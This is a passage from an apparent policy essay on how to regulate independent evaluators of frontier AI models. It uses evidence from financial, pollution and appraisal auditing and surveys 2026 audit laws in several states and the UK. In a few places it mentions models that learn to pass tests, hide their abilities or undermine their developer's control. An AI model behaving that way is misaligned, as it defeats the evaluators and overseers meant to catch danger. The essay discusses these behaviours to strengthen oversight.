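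There is less doubt that the PCAOB is under political pressure. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and made it reduce its staff. The PCAOB completed 37 enforcement actions in 2025, 27 per cent fewer than the year before, according to Cornerstone Research's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*. Its chair, Demetrios Logothetis, told an advisory group that he wants inspectors to use the firms' own assessments of which clients are risky, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). That could save time, but it would give firms some influence over where inspectors look.

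Under its plan for 2026 to 2030, the PCAOB will concentrate enforcement on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). This is a sensible use of scarce staff, but a regulator of AI evaluators could not safely copy it, because an evaluator might wrongly pass a dangerous model years before anyone could demonstrate damage.

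### Does discipline deter without being used?

A defender of disciplinary bodies could say that counting penalties misses most of their value, because people who behave well for fear of losing a licence never appear in the count. Lamoreaux's results support this, since auditors changed their reporting when inspectors merely gained access. An inspection can also hurt an audit firm without any formal penalty. Published findings expose firms to more lawsuits, according to research by Nathan Lundstrom, a former auditor, which the University of Kansas described in *Inspection reports expose audit firms to litigation, study finds* (2020). Swenson found in *The Association between PCAOB Inspection Reports and Seasoned Equity Offering Discounting* that when a smaller auditor had a deficient record, its clients had to sell new shares at a larger discount, which gives clients a reason to want a stricter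 auditor.

But deterrence depends on p, the chance that giving way to a client will cost a professional the licence. That chance has three parts:

p = P(file opened) × P(lapse recognised) × P(licence lost, once recognised).

Suppose inspectors open one file in ten, recognise half of the lapses in the files they open, and take away a licence for one recognised lapse in ten. Then p, the chance that a lapse leads to the loss of a licence, is 0.5 per cent, and the licence would have to be worth 200 times what the professional gains by giving way to deter anyone. If nobody opens files and the client never complains, p is close to zero however harsh the penalty.

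A regulator could inspect every major AI evaluation, because there are few frontier developers and few major evaluations each year. Recognising a lapse is harder. A board can do so only by comparing the evaluator's work with some standard, and where methods are unsettled, the nearest standard is what other evaluators usually do.

That standard would fall hardest on professionals whose judgment is unusual. In 1990 North Carolina's supreme court upheld the state medical board's decision to revoke the licence of George Guess, a family doctor who gave patients homoeopathic remedies. The board had no evidence that he had harmed anyone, but state law allowed it to punish any departure from prevailing medical practice, harmful or not. The board may well have been right about Guess, since homoeopathy doesn't work, but the same rule would have applied to a doctor whose unusual treatment did work.

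Courts have sometimes refused to treat common practice as a defence. When two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm in 1928, the tugs' owners pointed out that most tugs carried no reliable radio for weather warnings. Judge Learned Hand held them liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A board of practitioners would find it harder to rule this way, since it would be condemning its members' own methods. If AI evaluators commonly used a test that models had learned to recognise and pass, the board would be unlikely to punish them for it, but an evaluator who rejected the test and called a model dangerous might have to defend that decision at a hearing.

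## Does it matter more who chooses and pays the examiner?

Discipline deters examiners from giving way to clients by penalising those who do. Another approach is to reduce what an examiner gains by pleasing the client. Companies mostly choose and pay their own auditors, an arrangement known as auditee-pays. If that arrangement is the main source of pressure on examiners, changing it could do more for independence than any licence.

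### What an honest report costs

Suppose an examiner has found something that the client would hate to see published. Let V be the value of that client's future work, and q the added chance that an adverse finding will lose it. Hiding the finding is risky too. Let p now be the chance that someone detects a false report, and L everything the examiner would then lose, including fines, lawsuits and other clients as well as any licence. On self-interest alone, honest reporting pays when

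p × L ≥ q × V.

In a hypothetical example, one developer's future work is worth $20 million to a firm that evaluates AI models. An adverse finding would raise the chance of losing that work by 40 percentage points, so reporting it honestly has an expected cost of $8 million. A false report would cost the firm $30 million if anyone found out, but the chance of that is 5 per cent, so honesty avoids an expected loss of $1.5 million. The table shows how much each figure would have to change for honesty to be more profitable.

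| What changes | Honesty costs (qV) | Honesty protects (pL) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $8 million | $1.5 million |
| The chance of detection rises from 5% to 27% | $8 million | $8.1 million |
| The loss on detection rises from $30 million to $160 million | $8 million | $8 million |
| An outside body assigns the evaluator, which cuts q from 0.4 to 0.05 | $1 million | $1.5 million |

A licence mainly raises L. In this example it would have to raise L by $130 million, but a firm can't lose more than it has. Inspection raises p. Outside assignment lowers q, and can bring it close to zero if the client has no say in who examines it next.

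Because there are so few frontier developers, V is likely to be large for any evaluator that specialises in their models. V need not be money, since METR depends on developers for models and documents, not for funding. A legal right of access would remove that dependence, but paying METR from a central fund would not.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. Each factory chooses and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney smoke, and sends a report to the state regulator.

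These auditors already had something close to a licence. Each four-person team needed degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering, and the regulator had to recertify it every two years. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. The regulator could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports and void that auditor's reports on other plants. So L was substantial on paper, but p was close to zero because hardly anyone checked the readings. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would have cost around 40,000 rupees to do properly at a typical textile factory. Some auditors probably didn't take all the measurements they reported.

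Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe an experiment they ran with the regulator at all 473 eligible plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. For 2009 and 2010, a randomly chosen 233 of the plants had to follow new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
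- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of such a back-check but not when one would happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

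The other 240 plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers sent the college teams to a sample of these plants as well, without warning the auditors.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for airborne particles. Nearly three quarters of their readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit. The college teams found only 19 per cent of plants in that range and 59 per cent over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied with the law.

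The new rules cut these false reports by about 80 per cent, but auditors still reported 39 per cent of particle readings as just below the limit, while the college teams found 14 per cent there.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal under the new rules than under the old ones, so the reform did not work only by attracting more honest firms. Firms might have sent their better teams to the plants where someone would check, but they held the same certification at both kinds of plant and could lose it for their work at either. This is strong evidence that certification alone had not made these auditors honest.

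About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at the others, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. The size of this effect is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14.

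The improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Penalties probably explain this. When the regulator caught a plant emitting more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the utilities over 70 per cent of the time, but less than 10 per cent of the time when a plant was only slightly over. Honest audits changed plants' behaviour where the regulator was prepared to act on them. An honest report on a frontier model would likewise need a regulator, customer or insurer willing to act on it.

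### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment cannot fully isolate the effect of who chooses and pays the examiner, because every plant under the new rules received all the changes together, and there were too few plants to test each one separately. Assignment and central payment lowered q, back-checks raised p, and the bonus rewarded accuracy directly. The higher fee may also have raised L a little by making the work more valuable to keep.

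Duflo and colleagues argue that assignment, back-checks and higher fees depended on one another. Without back-checks, an assigned auditor could keep the higher fee and skip the measurements, or take a bribe from the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business even with back-checks. And an auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of taking samples has a reason to invent the results, whoever pays.

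Two findings give some clues about the separate effects. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules had been falling during 2009, but it jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonus began, with no similar jump elsewhere. Late in the experiment, audit firms reported more accurately on plants under the old rules if one of their clients had recently been back-checked. Both findings are evidence about checking and rewards for accuracy more than about who chose the auditor. They are weaker than the main results because nobody randomised when the bonus began.

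In Gujarat, certification achieved little when clients chose and paid their auditors and hardly anyone checked the work. Changing all of this at once achieved a great deal, so the results do not prove that choosing and paying the examiner matters more than checking the work. Other evidence suggests that each matters by itself. American inspectors improved auditors' reporting while companies still hired their own auditors, and social auditors recorded fewer violations when the factory paid.

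A back-check requires something a second person can measure. In Gujarat, a college team could sample the same chimney. A second team of AI evaluators could repeat a hacking test on the same model, and a large difference in results would be informative. But no one can yet remeasure the chance that a model would undermine its developer's control. For judgments of that kind, p will stay low, which makes lowering q more attractive.

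Random assignment would be harder to copy in a field with so few evaluators, each of whom may need months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where getting to know a client is costly, but longer assignments would give evaluators more time to befriend the developer's staff. Some people have already proposed assigning AI auditors centrally, and Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement that would stop developers from shopping around for a favourable auditor.

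### Licensed appraisers and the lenders who chose them

American property appraisers were licensed 20 years before they were protected from their clients. Hundreds of savings and loan associations failed in the 1980s, some after lending against overvalued property. Congress responded in 1989 with a law that made lenders use state-licensed or state-certified appraisers for many mortgages. The barriers to entry are now high, including college degrees and up to 3,000 hours of supervised experience, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Scathing Report Critiques The Appraisal Industry's Governance Issue*.

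An appraiser estimates a home's value so the lender knows whether selling it would cover an unpaid loan. A lender that keeps the loan should want an accurate figure. But brokers and loan staff typically earned their commission only if the loan went through, and many lenders sold their loans to investors, who took on the risk. *Appraisal Inflation and Private Mortgage Securitization* (2021) reports that, at thresholds where a slightly higher value could improve the loan's terms, refinancing appraisals were more inflated on loans that lenders sold than on loans they kept. The payer had less reason to want an accurate appraisal when someone else would bear the loss. AI developers would bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe, so their incentives are closer to those of the lenders that sold their loans.

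Lenders could easily punish an honest appraiser. In a survey of 500 experienced appraisers, about 55 per cent said they had felt pressure to inflate values, according to Inman's *Real estate's dirty little secret* (2005). By 2006 the figure had reached 90 per cent, according to the official inquiry into the financial crisis, quoted in Black (2014). Such surveys cannot show how many appraisers gave in. Investigative journalists said lenders had used blacklists to boycott appraisers who refused to inflate values, according to Inman's *Report lenders blacklisted appraisers* (2009). One of these lists, kept by the online lender Amerisave, named nearly 12,000 "ineligible" appraisers.

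In November 2007, New York's attorney general brought a case over appraisals for Washington Mutual, then a large mortgage lender. The bank had allegedly pressed eAppraiseIT, a company that arranged its appraisals, to use a list of approved appraisers. According to *AVM versus Appraisal-Based Underwriting in Refinance Mortgages* (Krivorotov and Lacour-Little, 2020), appraisers said they stayed on the list by giving favourable values and were removed for giving low ones, even if those were accurate.

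The case led to the Home Valuation Code of Conduct, which took effect in May 2009 and covered loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that dominated the mortgage market. Brokers could no longer choose the appraiser, and lenders had to separate their loan staff entirely from the people who dealt with appraisals. Congress ended the code in 2010 but wrote appraiser-independence rules into law, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2022). The lender still selected the appraiser, but the people whose pay depended on the valuation no longer made that choice. The reform therefore probably lowered q without bringing it near zero.

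Because the code did not cover every loan, researchers could compare how covered and uncovered loans changed after May 2009. Ding and Nakamura (2015), in *The Impact of the Home Valuation Code of Conduct*, found that appraisals on covered loans became at least 2.1 percentage points more likely to be below the agreed price. *Can regulation de-bias appraisers?* reports that inflated valuations fell by 16 per cent for refinancing at large lenders, although the effect was clear only in some kinds of market.

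Appraisers could lower their valuations just by becoming more cautious, so default rates are a useful further test. Shi and Zhang (2015), in *Appraisal inflation*, found that refinancing loans covered by the code and made after it took effect defaulted less often than uncovered ones. This fits with better valuations, but the two kinds of loan may have differed in other ways during the housing crash.

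The improvement was modest. Ding and Nakamura found that valuations were still inflated on average. Krivorotov and Lacour-Little cite research finding that more than 90 per cent of appraisals for home purchases between 2013 and 2017 were at or above the contract price, and Calem, Lambie-Hanson and Nakamura found that about 30 per cent matched it exactly. Many of these appraisals may be honest, since an agreed price is good evidence of a home's value. But appraisers know the price they need to reach, and honest estimates ought to fall below it more often.

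The code also had drawbacks. Lenders turned down more buyers because the home's appraised value was too low, and Ding and Nakamura think this may have deepened the fall in house prices. Many lenders handed the choice of appraiser to management companies, which often paid appraisers less and sometimes sent people who did not know the area. These companies also depended on lenders for business, and the Washington Mutual case had begun with pressure on one of them, eAppraiseIT. A body that assigned AI evaluators would have the same weakness if developers could choose among several such bodies.

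### A different payer, or more competitors

Bond-rating agencies judge how likely a company is to repay its debts. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies it rated, but Standard & Poor's (S&P) went on charging investors until July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds from 1971 to 1978. While only Moody's charged the companies, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared.

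On average, S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category, which saved the issuer $51,000 a year in interest in 1974 dollars. The study compared S&P's ratings with Moody's, not with later defaults, so S&P might have been correcting ratings that were too harsh before. But ratings rose only on bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating, and a general correction would not have been limited to those bonds.

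Long relationships may have a similar effect. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) found that companies that had been with a rating agency longer got better ratings than otherwise similar companies but did not default less often.

Charging investors does not guarantee honest ratings either. Some investors are allowed to hold only highly rated bonds but want the higher returns of riskier ones, so a generous rating suits them. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Anyone who paid for AI evaluations in place of developers could also prefer a particular result. A government might want its national AI companies to succeed, and a philanthropist who worries about catastrophe might welcome alarming results. An insurer would have a better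 reason to want accuracy, at least about the losses it covered.

Competition can make the problem worse when clients choose the examiner. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State and found that garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars. These garages were also more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed, because a driver could go to another garage next time. In the model, competition raises q.

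Training more AI evaluators would relieve a shortage of skilled people, but it could also make each evaluator easier to replace if developers still chose whom to hire. A licence that limited the number of evaluators would avoid this but prolong the shortage. If an outside body assigned the work, new evaluators could join without giving developers more people to choose from.

### Bias without a decision to lie

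The model assumes that examiners know what they have found and then decide whether to report it. Don Moore, Philip Tetlock, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman, who study judgment and organisations, argued in 2006 that this does not describe most auditors. People who would benefit from a particular conclusion tend to notice the evidence for it and question the evidence against it, while sincerely believing they are objective. Moore and his colleagues used the term "moral seduction" for the gradual process by which auditors come to see things as their clients do. On this view, an auditor may never knowingly sign a false statement, and so may never make the calculation about p and L.

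Bazerman, Moore and the economist George Loewenstein described an experiment on this in 2002. They gave 139 professional auditors several ambiguous accounting cases, and told some to imagine that the company had hired them and others that they worked for an outside investor. Those in the first group were about 30 per cent more likely to approve the company's accounting. Nobody's income depended on the answers, so merely imagining a client seems to have been enough to shift their judgment. The lack of real consequences also limits the result, because auditors facing a real lawsuit might take more care.

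Home appraisals hint at something similar outside the laboratory. When people refinance, they give the lender an estimate of their home's value, and the rules forbid anyone to pass it on to the appraiser. Krivorotov and Lacour-Little examined 9 million refinancing appraisals and found that around 7 per cent matched the owner's estimate exactly. They think this is too many for coincidence, so someone was presumably leaking the estimates. Yet appraisers who matched the estimate did not have more work than others, so the prospect of more business is not an obvious explanation. The appraisers may have been trying to please people, or may have let the owner's estimate influence their own.

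If much bias is unconscious, a licensing board's threats will do little to reduce it. A worried evaluator may simply defend the same lenient conclusion more carefully. If clients did not choose their evaluators, evaluators would begin examining the evidence with one less reason to want a particular answer. Evaluators could also commit to a test and a failure threshold before they see any results, which would leave less room for a favourable reading.

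The Gujarat experiment offers only limited reassurance here. Duflo and colleagues present it partly as a test of whether ties to a client still influence auditors under better incentives, and those incentives did change what auditors reported. But the auditors had apparently been inventing numbers just below a legal limit, which people seldom do unknowingly. Evaluators judging whether a developer's safety case is convincing have far more room to deceive themselves.

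### When reputation keeps a paid examiner honest

Defenders of auditee-pays can reasonably reply that clients have no reason to pay an examiner who approves everyone, because nobody would believe the approval. Examiners should therefore protect their reputation for accuracy, even when that means disappointing a client. In the model, damage to that reputation is part of L, possibly a large part.

Some of the Gujarat auditors behaved this way. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *What Does Reputation Buy?*, measured the accuracy of 17 audit firms at plants that chose their own auditor. Most firms reported less pollution than the college teams found, the worst by a wide margin, but a few were accurate. More accurate firms seemed to earn higher fees, about 12 per cent more at the 75th percentile of accuracy than at the 25th, though with so few firms this could be chance.

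Plants with the more accurate auditors also received about 22 per cent fewer costly penalties, such as closure orders. Duflo and colleagues think relatively clean plants hired honest auditors to show the regulator that they had little to hide. The head of the regulator said the agency knew which auditors were good and which were bad.

But honest auditors served a niche in a market where most reports were unreliable. Dirty plants did not want credible reports, and the law let them buy unreliable ones. Reputation probably worked as well as it did because the regulator inspected about 80 per cent of the plants in a typical year and could compare its findings with the auditors' reports.

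Investors may also recognize some flattering ratings. Mählmann found that they paid less for bonds from companies with long relationships with their rating agencies than the ratings alone would justify. This protects investors to some extent, but it did not stop the agencies from giving the ratings.

Having only a few large examiners can help, since each has more reputation to lose. Duflo and colleagues accept this but add that even very concentrated American markets have not kept reporting reliable without regulatory oversight. Arthur Andersen kept Enron as a client despite having one of the most valuable reputations in accounting.

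Reputation should be most effective as a check on AI evaluators when their claims are soon tested. If an evaluator reports that a model cannot break into a certain kind of network, and users get it to do so within weeks of release, other researchers will notice and remember. But a mistaken assurance that a model would not undermine its developer's control could go uncorrected for years, while the evaluator kept winning work from developers who liked the answer.

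## What rules for AI evaluators have been enacted or proposed?

Lawmakers have so far let the examined company choose and pay its examiner. In 2026 California created a compulsory register of AI auditors, and Illinois required the largest developers to hire an auditor every year. Both laws let developers choose any eligible auditor. The new rules deal mostly with conflicts of interest and what an audit report must contain.

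### California's register

California's AB 1405 became law on 9 September 2026. From 1 January 2029, anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" must register with the state's Government Operations Agency, which will charge an annual fee. According to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor must supply contact details, the California laws under which it works, any certificates it holds, a short description of its services and its standard operating procedure, which it may redact to protect trade secrets. It does not have to pass an exam or show minimum experience, and the agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement.

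The law requires auditors to be competent but lets them assess their own competence. They must ensure that each team collectively has the knowledge for the job, and must follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". The agency may add standards of competence later, so it might be able to introduce an exam without asking the legislature, which would make registration close to licensing.

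A covered AI audit is one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. California already requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so an evaluator who checked whether a developer was following its framework would probably have to register, while one who only tested whether a model could break into a computer network probably would not. An earlier draft covered only audits required by a state statute, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405*. California had no such statute as of July 2026, according to the same committee's analysis of a companion bill, *SB 813* (2026), so under that definition the register could have covered no audits when it opened.

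Registered auditors may accept reasonable payment from the company they audit, which the law does not treat as a conflict of interest in itself. They may not audit their own work, or take a client if another financial, business or employment tie would be expected to impair their independence. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client in a role with material responsibility for the matter under audit.

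Lawmakers weakened the rule on auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit. An earlier draft barred this for 12 months after the audit. The final law only forbids individuals to seek, negotiate or accept such a job while they are taking part in the audit, so they can apply to the developer as soon as their work on it ends. Financial auditing has stricter rules for senior jobs. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a firm cannot audit a company whose chief executive or chief financial officer worked on the company's audit for that firm within the previous year.

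The narrower rule is defensible. Audit teams and developers recruit from the same small group of people, and a year's exclusion from the employers that pay best might keep many of them out of auditing. But that high pay also makes a job one of the most valuable things a developer can offer an evaluator, and the final law does not address evaluators who are hoping for one.

The auditor must give the client a signed report that describes the results, anything within the audit's scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in the evidence or access. That should make it harder to pass off a restricted examination as a full one. However, the law does not require anyone to publish the report or send it to the state, so a developer that refused access may be the only one to read about the refusal.

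The law creates no routine inspections like the PCAOB's, so enforcement will depend mainly on complaints. Any individual can report a registered auditor through the agency's website. The agency may then investigate, remove the auditor from the register after giving it a chance to correct or contest the problem, and refer the case to the attorney general. Because audit reports can stay private, the people best placed to complain will usually work for the auditor or the developer, and the developer's employees have little reason to complain about a lenient auditor. The law protects an auditor's employees if they tell the authorities that their firm is breaking the rules, for example by softening its conclusions, but not if they report a danger found at the developer.

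Licensed accountants must register, but the law treats them as meeting its rules on independence and competence if they follow their own profession's code and standards. This seems to include any competence standards the agency adds later, so a future exam for AI auditors might not apply to accountants. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the state's Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its existing procedures. In Abbott's terms, accountants have secured some jurisdiction over AI auditing before AI evaluators have a profession of their own. Accountants bring long-established rules on conflicts of interest, but their licence is not evidence that they understand AI models.

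### Official verifiers that nobody has to hire

California enacted SB 813 at the same time. It requires the Government Operations Agency to decide, by 1 January 2028, how an auditor can earn the title of "independent verification organization". Auditors must demonstrate expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and in choosing how to measure them. The process resembles accreditation, because applicants must submit their qualifications and proposed methods for the agency to judge. The agency must also set procedures for withdrawing the title and consider grounds such as misrepresentation, conflicts of interest and cybersecurity lapses.

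Press accounts of the law's institutions conflict, probably because the bill changed so much. In one early version, the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the developer could have used the certificate as a defence in court. A later draft reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. By July 2026 the bill instead proposed a seven-member state commission that would have written safety standards for AI systems and models.

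The final text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) contains neither the private certifiers nor the commission. The agency sets criteria for verifiers after consulting working groups that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Developers do not have to hire a verifier. In a lawsuit, an audit that followed a recognised standard counts as relevant evidence but does not decide the case. *Legislature Approves McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary but also quotes the senator promising that the law "will ensure the creation of" independent assessments.

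The certificate would have greatly helped a developer facing a lawsuit, which would have given developers a reason to choose a lenient verifier. Removing the legal protection removed that incentive, but it also removed the most obvious reason to hire a verifier.

A verifier may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses if the payment does not depend on the result. The agency must also consider whether the verifier has any "operational or management dependence" on that company. Read strictly, this criterion could exclude METR for its free model time and Transluce for its use of OpenAI's computing power, but it would mean very little if read loosely. Verifiers must report each year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and any relevant changes in funding, but they need not report their findings.

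Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the two laws were a first step towards audit requirements and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

### Illinois makes audits compulsory

California has set rules for auditors but does not require frontier developers to hire one. In July 2026, Illinois became the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety obligations on large AI developers, and the first to require them to hire an outside auditor, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

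The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires yearly outside audits of some AI companies from 1 January 2028. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Each company must write a safety framework that covers matters like how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe. The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the Act's rules on frameworks, transparency and public statements.

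The audit mostly checks whether developers follow their own frameworks. Each developer sets its own danger thresholds, so one with a lax framework could follow it perfectly and receive a clean report. But the same section of the Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith, so an auditor checking compliance with the whole section may have to consider whether a developer's claims about risk are true. That would require the kind of judgment METR made about Anthropic's risk report.

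The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the audit's result. The developer must provide all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. This gives auditors a legal right to access that evaluators now have to negotiate for. But the developer may require auditors to read the material on its premises and may stop them from taking notes or making copies.

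Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions and must describe and justify them as far as the reasons for secrecy allow. Because state officials are entitled only to the redacted copy, they could not compare the auditor's conclusions with the full evidence, whereas a PCAOB inspector can do so by reading an audit firm's files.

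Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, the penalty for a first violation would be at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

*Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) points out that the Illinois law provides for no licence, certificate, register or disciplinary board for auditors, and so "describes a profession that does not exist". Malackowski and Malackowski co-founded a company that sells AI assurance and would presumably benefit if such a profession emerged, but they are right that it does not yet exist. Accounting firms know how to audit an organisation against stated controls but would have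 to add expertise in frontier models, while specialist evaluators have that expertise but little experience of compliance audits.

They also say that evaluators' research relationships with developers are the one arrangement the statute forbids, but the text is narrower and forbids a financial interest. The Act does not define that term. A research agreement without payment may not count as a financial interest, and it is harder to say whether free model time does. Latham & Watkins expects the requirements to leave few qualified candidates at first and advises developers to start looking for auditors now.

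### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City already had a similar audit law for a different kind of AI. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that scores or screens people for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool in advance.

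The central calculation is simple. For each sex and each racial or ethnic group, the auditor works out an impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group.

If a tool puts forward 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Anyone with the data can repeat the calculation, whereas evaluators can answer few questions about frontier models in such a repeatable way. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and go on using the tool. Auditors do not need a licence or registration, but they must not have helped to develop or use the tool, and must not have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor.

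Few employers have published the required documents. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18, under 5 per cent, and notices to candidates from 13. Many of the others may have broken no rule, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider cannot tell whether an employer with no published report had no such tool, interpreted the definition to suit itself, or ignored the law.

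An employer with a bad ratio also has good reason to keep it private, because a rejected candidate could cite it in a discrimination suit. The fine for a first violation is at most $500.

Enforcement has depended on complaints, as it will in California. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city's consumer and worker protection department had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, operators misdirected three quarters of them. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

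The Illinois law avoids some of these faults. It applies above fixed thresholds of computing power and revenue, so a developer has less room to decide that it is exempt, and the public will be able to identify the few companies that must file a report. But like the New York law, it has the weakness of setting no minimum standard of safety or fairness for the audited system.

### A licence in Virginia, a profession in Britain

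Virginia came closest to creating a licence, though for organisations rather than individual evaluators. As introduced, its bill HB 797 would have had the state's information technology agency license organisations that verify AI systems, according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026). The legislature turned the bill into a study. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) required the commission to assess whether a framework for these organisations was feasible, including whether measurable indicators of risk exist. The commission had to consider licensing only if it first recommended a framework, and its report was due by 1 November 2026.

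The British government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) favours certifying or registering individual practitioners as the first step in improving the quality of AI assurance, a broad term for checking that AI systems are trustworthy. The government also considered certifying particular methods, such as bias audits, and accrediting firms. Certifying methods risked implying a consensus that did not exist, and would make it harder for firms to update their services. Accreditation would need general requirements for firms that do very different kinds of work. Even for practitioners, the government warned that setting up a regulated professional body straight away might be premature.

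In June 2026 the government announced a consortium to lay the groundwork. BCS, the chartered institute for IT, leads it, and Emma McGuigan, a BCS fellow, chairs it. BCS lists the other founding members as the national accreditation, standards and measurement bodies, the Ada Lovelace Institute (a research organisation), the Chartered Quality Institute, and two independent experts. The list includes no organisation that specialises in testing frontier models. The trade association techUK runs an industry advisory group, which *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (techUK, 2026) describes as a channel for companies that build, buy and deploy AI.

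The consortium's first-year tasks, due by about mid-2027, include writing a skills framework and a voluntary code of ethics covering behaviour, independence and accountability. The consortium will probably propose a professional register so that people can show they follow the code. It will also map what information different kinds of assurance require, as a basis for guidelines to clients. Certification may come later, probably starting with auditors. None of this would give evaluators a right to see developers' systems or stop unregistered people from doing the work.

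Much of this fits Larson's account. BCS had called for the registration of AI assurance professionals before the government chose it to lead the consortium, and professional bodies earn money and standing from registers. The government's purpose is also partly commercial. It valued the British assurance market at about £1 billion in 2024 and hopes that certified staff will win firms more business. Despite these motives, the plan could be useful. A common list of skills could help customers who cannot tell a good assessor from a poor one, and most of the roughly 12,500 people working in the British market will never examine a frontier model. But the scheme is designed to increase clients' confidence, and it has no obvious way to make practitioners report findings that clients don't want.

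### Private certificates and evaluators' own rules

Professional associations already offer credentials in AI auditing and governance. ISACA, an association for IT auditors, offers a certificate called Advanced in AI Audit to people who already hold a recognised audit qualification. The International Association of Privacy Professionals certifies specialists in AI governance. Such certificates may be useful to employers, but the British roadmap found their quality hard to establish and noted that none of those available in 2025 were issued by a UKAS-accredited organisation. They also test general principles of governance and auditing, so holding one doesn't show that someone can detect whether a model is hiding its abilities.

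Evaluators of frontier models have written some rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions on access, independence and transparency for third-party evaluations. Its open letter on embedded evaluators is stricter about editorial control and other business with developers than California's law, AB 1405. That law leaves publication to the client and forbids other business only where it would be expected to impair independence.

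The forum has no board that can suspend a member from practice, so the conditions work only as far as evaluators hold one another to them. This is the kind of agreement Davis had in mind. But a developer could still hire a large consultancy that had not signed and would accept terms the signatories had refused.

### Proposals that go further

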